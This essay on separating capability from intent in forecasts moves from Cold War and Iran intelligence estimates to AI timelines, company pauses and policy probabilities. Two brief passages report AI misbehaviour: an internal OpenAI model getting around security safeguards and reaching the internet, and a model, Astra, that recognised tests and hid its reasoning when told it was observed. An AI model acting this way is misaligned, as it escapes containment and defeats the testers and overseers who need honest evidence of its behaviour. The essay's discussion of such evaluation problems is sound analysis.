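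North Korea was visibly trying to build such a missile, so its failures are evidence that it could not do so as quickly as the Commission thought. Iran's lack of tests is much weaker evidence, since Iran may have chosen not to try. A judgment that a country could do something is hard to disprove if the country never attempts it.

The Commission made its judgment even harder to grade by not defining what counted as a decision. Its defenders could say that North Korea's real decision came soon after Kim Jong Un took power at the end of 2011, which would make the five-year estimate almost exactly right. The Commission could have prevented such arguments by counting the five years from an observable event, such as the first test of a large enough engine.

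### The 2007 Iran estimate

On 3 December 2007 the US government released the main judgments of a new estimate on Iran, which ODNI (2007) published. They included judgments about Iran's conduct, its intentions and its technical ability:

| Judgment | Subject | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Iran halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003 | conduct | high |
| It had not restarted the programme by mid-2007 | conduct | moderate |
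| At a minimum, it was keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons | intent | moderate to high |
| It could have enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon by late 2009 at the earliest, but this was very unlikely | capability | moderate |
| It would probably be able to produce that much between 2010 and 2015 | capability | moderate |
| It would not be able to produce enough plutonium before about 2015 | capability | high |

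The agencies also wrote that they did not know whether Iran currently intended to develop nuclear weapons. In 2005 they had judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop them (Carnegie Endowment, 2007). In a note on the estimate's scope, the agencies explained that its ten-year period suited capabilities better than intentions, which are harder to estimate that far ahead.

The estimate included two disagreements. The State Department's intelligence bureau, which had dissented on Iraq in 2002, thought Iran was unlikely to have enough enriched uranium before 2013, because it expected technical and management problems. The Department of Energy and the National Intelligence Council had only moderate confidence that the 2003 halt covered the whole weapons programme.

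Many readers took the opening words about the halt to mean that the danger had passed. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, called the estimate a "great victory". President George W. Bush found the wording "eye-popping" and wrote that support for new sanctions faded in Europe, Russia and China. But the agencies had not changed their dates for enriched uranium. Thomas Fingar, who chaired the council that produced the estimate, had planned to emphasise this to the press.

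*CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013) explains how this happened. A footnote defined the "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design and secret work on uranium. It excluded the enrichment that Iran had declared as civilian, which the sanctions were meant to stop. The estimate opened with the halt because new rules, written after the failure over Iraq, required analysts to highlight any change from earlier judgments. The dates were less prominent because they had not changed.

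The agencies had also written the estimate for officials who already knew the subject. On 27 November the agencies' heads decided not to publish any of it. Bush declassified the main judgments a few days later because he expected them to leak, and his staff couldn't rewrite them without seeming to manipulate the evidence. The published judgments did not explain that uranium enrichment, not weapon design, would determine how soon Iran could have a bomb.

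Suppose a country needs five more years to enrich enough uranium for a bomb and two years to design one, and can do both at once. It could pause the design work for three years and still have a bomb in five. The pause would reveal something about the country's intentions without changing the earliest date it could have a bomb.

The halt was uncertain evidence of intent, too. The agencies thought Iran had stopped mainly because of international pressure, and inferred that it weighed drawbacks against benefits. Henry Kissinger suggested that the American invasions of two neighbouring countries might have frightened Iran into stopping. If so, it might resume the work once the United States looked weaker. The agencies had taken four years to discover the halt and weren't sure they would quickly notice a restart.

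Treverton thinks the estimate should have either covered all of Iran's nuclear work or opened with a prominent warning about what it left out. Stephen Hadley, Bush's national security adviser, suggested a pie chart with a larger slice for enrichment than for weapon design, to show that enrichment mattered more. Two sentences at the top would probably have been enough: "Iran stopped designing a nuclear weapon in 2003. We still expect it to be able to make enough uranium for one between 2010 and 2015."

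The estimate's judgments have held up well. Intelligence chiefs repeated its main judgments into 2012, and new information tended to confirm the halt. In April 2014, Secretary of State John Kerry said Iran would need about two months to produce enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon if it chose to. Iran had therefore gained the capability within the predicted period but had not built a bomb. A reader who had taken the dates as a forecast of an Iranian bomb would have judged the same prediction wrong.

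### The effort behind a technical date

All these dates assumed that a country would work at a certain pace. ORE's worst case assumed the pace of the American wartime project. By July 1949 the agencies were assuming that the Soviet Union would solve its remaining problems "in a reasonably expeditious manner", because military planners wanted a safe estimate. The Rumsfeld Commission counted the years from a country's decision to build a missile. In 2005 the agencies thought Iran could have enough material for a weapon by the end of the decade only if it made faster progress than it had until then.

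A government decides how much effort to put into a weapon, so a capability date always includes some judgment of intent. Analysts can make this clear by giving dates for more than one level of effort, which shows how much sooner the government could finish if it tried harder. Suppose a missile takes 6,000 engineer-years to develop. If the work divides perfectly, a government that assigns 1,000 engineers will need six years, and one that assigns 3,000 will need two. Real work divides less well, because some steps take a minimum time however many people work on them. A reactor, for example, has to run for months before anyone can extract plutonium from its fuel.

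In the Soviet case, analysts knew that the rival was trying hard. A September 1947 review, reprinted by the CIA (1994), listed the atomic bomb among the aims of an intensive Soviet research programme. But analysts mistakenly treated poor ore as a limit, when it mostly made uranium slow and very expensive to produce. Getting a ton of uranium from ore that is 1–2% uranium means processing 25 to 50 times as much rock as with 50% ore, but a government can do it if it wants the uranium badly enough. After the test, CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949) credited the result to the "top priority" that the Soviet Union had given the programme. Analysts who say that something can't happen before a certain date should therefore check whether more money and people could overcome the obstacle.

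These three cases show that a technical date can depend on a decision, but they can't show how often such dates are wrong or in which direction forecasters should adjust them. The Soviet date was much too late, the Commission's five years were probably too short for North Korea, and the Iranian dates were about right. All three cases are also famous because they caused a scandal or a political fight, and officials rarely commission a history of an estimate that proved right without controversy. Americans were judging a secretive rival each time, so the errors may be larger than they would be for a more open programme.

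Wheaton's *Looking at the Fine Print* describes a graduate student's comparison of 40 years of American estimates with what later happened. Judgments that used words of probability were right about 75% of the time, and those that used words of certainty only about half the time. The agencies used words of certainty in the Iranian plutonium judgment, writing that Iran "will not be technically capable" and giving no probability. Sorting the same 40 years of judgments by whether they concerned capability or intent would show which kind the agencies get right more often.

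## Separating and joining capability and intent in AI forecasts

AI forecasters can avoid the confusion that the missile estimates caused by giving the chance of arrival under each policy that governments and companies might adopt, along with the chance of each policy. Anyone who wants a single figure can then combine them:

P(arrival by a date) = Σ P(policy) × P(arrival by that date under the policy)

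The policies have to cover every possibility without overlapping, so that their probabilities add up to 100%. Suppose a forecaster gives a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if development goes at full speed, and a 15% chance if there is a substantial slowdown. The forecaster also thinks a slowdown has a 30% chance of happening. The overall chance of an SAR by the end of 2027 is:

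0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 15% = 46.5%

Anyone who has to prepare for whatever happens needs this overall figure. But very different views can produce the same figure, as with these three invented forecasters:

| Forecaster | Chance of a slowdown | SAR by end of 2027 at full speed | SAR by end of 2027 with a slowdown | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 50% | 15% | 46.5% |
| B | 30% | 60% | 15% | 46.5% |
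| C | 50% | 78% | 15% | 46.5% |

A and C are 28 points apart on the technology and 40 points apart on the politics, but the forecasters would seem to agree if they published only the last column. If governments ruled out a slowdown, A would move to 50% and C to 78%. A minister deciding whether to impose a slowdown wants to know how much it would reduce the chance of an early SAR. A's estimate is 35 points and C's is 63.

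A reader who accepts B's view of the technology but gives a slowdown only a 10% chance can substitute that number and get 55.5%. Given only the 46.5%, the reader couldn't tell which part to dispute. Separate figures also make grading fairer. If somebody does slow AI development, a late SAR is not evidence about whether B's 60% was right, but a grader can still score B's 30% and 15%.

The formula needs the chance that the capability arrives in those futures where nobody actually slows AI down. It is easy to use a 60% based on the AI Futures Project's dates instead, but those dates describe the fastest feasible path, which is what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. The two chances can differ because, in many of the futures where nobody slows AI down, AI will have progressed slowly and given nobody a reason to act.

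Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast or slow:

| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a slowdown | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| SAR by end of 2027 at full speed | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| SAR by end of 2027 with a slowdown | 25% | 5% | 15% |

The averages are B's three numbers, but the overall chance of an SAR is now only 42.5%:

0.5 × (0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 25%) + 0.5 × (0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 5%) = 42.5%

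It is lower because slowdowns happen mostly in the futures where they prevent an early arrival. Multiplying one group's full-speed forecast by another group's odds of a slowdown therefore tends to give too high a figure. The correction is four points here and would be larger if governments reacted more strongly to fast progress.

### Anthropic's training delay of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he said the company was acting preemptively, not in response to a security incident. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that the delay will last at least six weeks, and that Anthropic will extend it if safety work has not gone well enough by January.

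Outsiders can check little about these decisions by Anthropic. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see the training start. But it notes that Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on October 26, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. A company can face legal action for a false statement in a prospectus, so the prospectus is better evidence than the essay that a training run was really delayed. Outsiders can't predict from either document when the delay will end, because only Anthropic judges whether the work is good enough.

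How much the delay postpones dangerous capabilities is a separate, technical question. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate a median of two to three days, and thought this was slightly too low. Six weeks shrinks to a few days largely because Anthropic held up one training run and carried on with its research. Lifland also modelled waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new frontier model to make later models more capable:

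| Measure | Who has decided what | Median postponement |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delayed by six weeks | Anthropic has announced it | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI takes over AI research | Anthropic has adopted the wait as an experiment | about 2 weeks for an SAR and 4 weeks for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) |
| 60–90-day wait from January 2027 | Amodei has proposed it as a law | about 2 months for an SAR and 3.5–5 months for TED-AI |

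The last column assumes that companies follow each measure, but the middle column shows how little of this anyone has promised. For the proposed law, Lifland also generously assumed that the wait would apply to every small improvement in a model. A newspaper that reported "new rule delays AI by two months" would be presenting a proposal as a forecast.

Amodei called the six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was describing how much of its lead Anthropic might give up, while Lifland was estimating how much later the danger would come. Both can be right, because a delay can use up much of a company's lead without postponing the danger by much.

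How much one company's pause delays an AI milestone overall depends on its rivals. Suppose Anthropic would reach a milestone in 12 months and its closest rival in 13. If Anthropic alone paused for three months, the milestone would be delayed by only one month, because the rival would reach it first. The delay would be three months if the rival paused for three months too. With a 20% chance that the rival follows, the expected delay is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3, or 1.4 months, and most of the uncertainty in that figure is about the rival's intentions.

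Nobody has published a good estimate of what Anthropic's real rivals will do. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet. On the day of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, and its president, Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, but Lotz reports no new delay. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) notes that OpenAI has said in its safety framework since 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

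AI companies have also quickly fallen short of their promises. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic and then OpenAI promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, and that neither has fully provided it. On this evidence, OpenAI seems more likely to pause because of its own security problems than to match a pause at Anthropic.

Anthropic's intentions would be clearer if Amodei stated what they depend on. He has called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz would like him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. The answer would separate what Amodei wants from what he expects others to do, and the two require different evidence.

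The delay also matters for the November forecasts, which are conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown. With a threshold of three months, those forecasts still apply after a six-week delay, but a long enough extension in January would void them.

### What AI 2027 predicted about China

*AI 2027* predicted both China's technical ability and its government's choices. It forecast that in mid-2026 Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American ones. It also forecast that the Chinese government would consolidate the country's AI projects and make computing power a high priority.

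The AI Futures Project checked both predictions in August 2026. The gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index was about four months, which would mean that a Chinese model had already matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The group doubted this, so it suspected that the true gap was longer and judged the six-month figure basically right. It had seen no sign of the consolidation, and its members said they would probably have heard about it, though they weren't experts on China.

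The capability forecast may have done better than the intent forecast because it predicted continuity, rather than because capability is easier to forecast. The two predictions were that the technical gap would last and that the government's policy would change, and predictions that things will stay the same often do well on any subject. A prediction that China's AI companies would remain separate would have correctly forecast a decision. A fair test would compare predictions of continuity for both capability and intent, and predictions of change for both, over many countries and years.

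The two results are also not equally secure. Anyone can run a released Chinese model on a benchmark, whereas a government could start pooling its companies' resources quietly. And the measured gap depends partly on when American companies release their models. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei has said that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June. Such a delay can shorten the gap between released models by months without any change in either country's engineering ability.

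One such contrast can still help a reader use the rest of the scenario. The reader can keep the six-month gap as a working assumption, but any later event that depends on the Chinese government having pooled its companies' chips needs a new date or a new cause.

### Reading a date that a company or a government has set

In October 2025 Altman said it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He called these goals the core of the company's research programme, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026).

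The March 2028 target is good evidence that OpenAI will work hard to automate research, since a company that organises its research around that goal will probably spend heavily on it. The date is much less useful as a forecast, because "plausible" could mean 20% or 60% and there is no test for "a legitimate AI researcher". It is also a message to investors, who have more reason to pay for chips if they expect a large return within a few years.

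A company can keep its target date even when the evidence about timing changes. OpenAI repeated its March 2028 target in September 2026, after outside forecasters had spent a year moving their own dates back and forth by years. The AI Futures Project now expects an SAR in 2027, before OpenAI's target, although an SAR may be the harder milestone. The unchanged date doesn't show that OpenAI's median forecast is March 2028.

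OpenAI announced in September that it had met the intern goal on time. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI both chose this definition and decided that its system met it. The definition doesn't specify a success rate, which matters because the company's agents still failed most four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents rarely did high-level planning and that people still set priorities and assessed results. Meeting the intern goal is real progress but only modest evidence about March 2028, since a researcher has to choose what to study.

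OpenAI has also made the later goal conditional. It says it does not know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely, and that development should depend on keeping humans in control. If March 2028 passes without an automated researcher, OpenAI could say that it had failed or that it had held back. Publishing two probabilities now would prevent a dispute over which was true. One is the chance that OpenAI could build the system by then at full speed, and the other is the chance that it will continue at full speed.

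A prospectus is a useful check on dates given in a livestream because the lawyers who write it have reason to list what could go wrong. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's prospectus warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. OpenAI's investors would want to see the same warning alongside the company's March 2028 date.

China's aim of displacing the United States as the top AI power by 2030 is also a target, but the date comes from American intelligence agencies, which could be wrong about the aim. To turn the statement into a forecast, a reader would need a test for "top AI power", the chance that China keeps trying, and the chance that it succeeds if it keeps trying. With invented figures of 80% and 15%, the a forecast would be 12%, plus the chance that China stops trying and becomes the top AI power anyway.

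The 2030 aim is also relative, unlike an SAR. Chinese labs a few months behind could take the lead without speeding up if American companies paused for long enough. The chance of success therefore depends on decisions in Washington and San Francisco as well as Beijing, and a forecast should give separate probabilities with and without an American slowdown.

### A workshop on what the US government will do

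The probability of a policy is usually the hardest number to find for the combining formula. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a careful attempt to estimate one. In a three-hour workshop, six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy estimated the chance that a project led by the US government would be the first to build a very powerful AI system.

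The organisers defined the system as one that makes leading teams' research on algorithms ten times as fast. In principle, judges could test this by comparing one week of a team's work using the system with ten weeks of its work without recent AI, not knowing which was which. The organisers counted a project as government-led only if the government decided when to start and stop development and also acquired the finished model. A company's project would not count if the president could halt its training run but never did, and the company kept the model.

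Participants assumed that someone in the United States would build the system by 2035, so they didn't have to forecast the technology. Any disagreement was about the government's role.

Before they gave their estimates, the organisers showed them 35 past American innovations in five reference classes, which are groups of similar cases that give a starting probability:

| Reference class | Share led by the US government |
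|---|---|
| Megaprojects | 78% |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | 63% |
| Technologies with civilian and military uses | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% |
| Past AI developments | 23% |

The participants then discussed the question and estimated again, without having to reach a consensus. Their average was 34%, with the forecasters at 28% and the policy experts at 40%. They thought the most likely form was a government-led consortium of laboratories, at 14%, followed by a single private contractor, at 9%. They gave nationalising a company partway through a 4% chance. If the government led the project, they gave a 46% chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control it, which makes the overall chance about 16%.

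The average 90% interval ran from 11% to 61%, and the choice of reference class alone could justify most of that range. The starting estimate is 78% if advanced AI is seen as another megaproject, but 23% if it is seen as more of the same AI research. Discussion barely changed the participants' estimates. The workshop's main achievement was to state the decision precisely enough for people to disagree about it, and to publish an estimate when most writers had just assumed that a government project was or wasn't coming.

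The 34% can't be used in the formula as the chance of a slowdown, because a government could lead a project in order to go faster, or slow private companies without leading a project. The figure also covers every arrival date up to 2035, but the participants thought that rapid progress might leave the government too little time to set up a project. By that reasoning, someone who now expects such a system in 2027 or 2028 should put the chance of a government-led project well below 34%. The estimate of intent therefore depends on the capability forecast, and the government's role needs separate probabilities for early and late arrival.

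### When a published date changes the decision

A capability date can also change policy just because people read it. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter that began from the companies' forecast that they could be close to automating AI research. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* recounts that the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to slow AI development deliberately, but didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. In November, Lifland and colleagues went further, arguing from their own forecast that a pause was urgent because companies were not on course to align an SAR by 2027.

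The same kind of message can push other readers to go faster. In his first essay on slowing down, in September, Amodei argued that AI was advancing too quickly for the companies to control. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported the proposal. President Trump rejected it, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI. The workshop's organisers had a similar worry about forecasts of decisions, warning that overconfident claims about a coming American government project could lead other nations to start their own, which might set off an arms race.

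We can use the formula to estimate how large these effects could be. Suppose B publishes the 60% full-speed figure and it alarms governments enough to raise the chance of a slowdown from 30% to 50%. The overall chance of an SAR by the end of 2027 falls from 46.5% to 37.5%. Suppose instead that it sets off a race, so that the chance of a slowdown drops to 10% and extra spending raises the full-speed figure to 65%. The overall chance then rises to 60%. In either case, B's published overall figure of 46.5% would be wrong, even if all of B's estimates were correct at the time of writing.

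B should publish the parts separately and say which of them readers might change, because nobody knows how governments respond to forecasts precisely enough to calculate an overall figure that remains correct after people have read it. Suppose, for example, that the chance of a slowdown always equals the overall figure B publishes. Publishing 46.5% would then make the true chance of an SAR about 39%, whereas publishing 41.4% would make it 41.4%, which matches the forecast.

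Forecasters may also want their forecasts to influence people. An early date helps someone campaigning for a pause, and it also helps a company raising money. This is no reason to dismiss Lifland and colleagues, who published the evidence and calculations behind their dates, but it is a reason to check their full-speed figure separately from the policy they recommend. That policy also depends on another estimate of intent. Lifland writes that the United States should pause and try to negotiate with China, and should resume only if talks fail and China seems determined to race, and then as slowly as it can without losing. A reader could accept an SAR date of 2027 and reject that plan, or the reverse.

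### Ability and disposition in AI systems

Testers of AI systems also have to distinguish what a model can do from what it is disposed to do. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, but a failure may only mean that the testers gave it poor tools or instructions. Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret, because a model that can recognise a test might behave differently elsewhere. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI's model Astra, which was extremely good at hacking, could tell that it was being tested about half the time. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A single "safety score" would have hidden the fact that the testers had strong evidence of the model's abilities but weak evidence of how it would behave.
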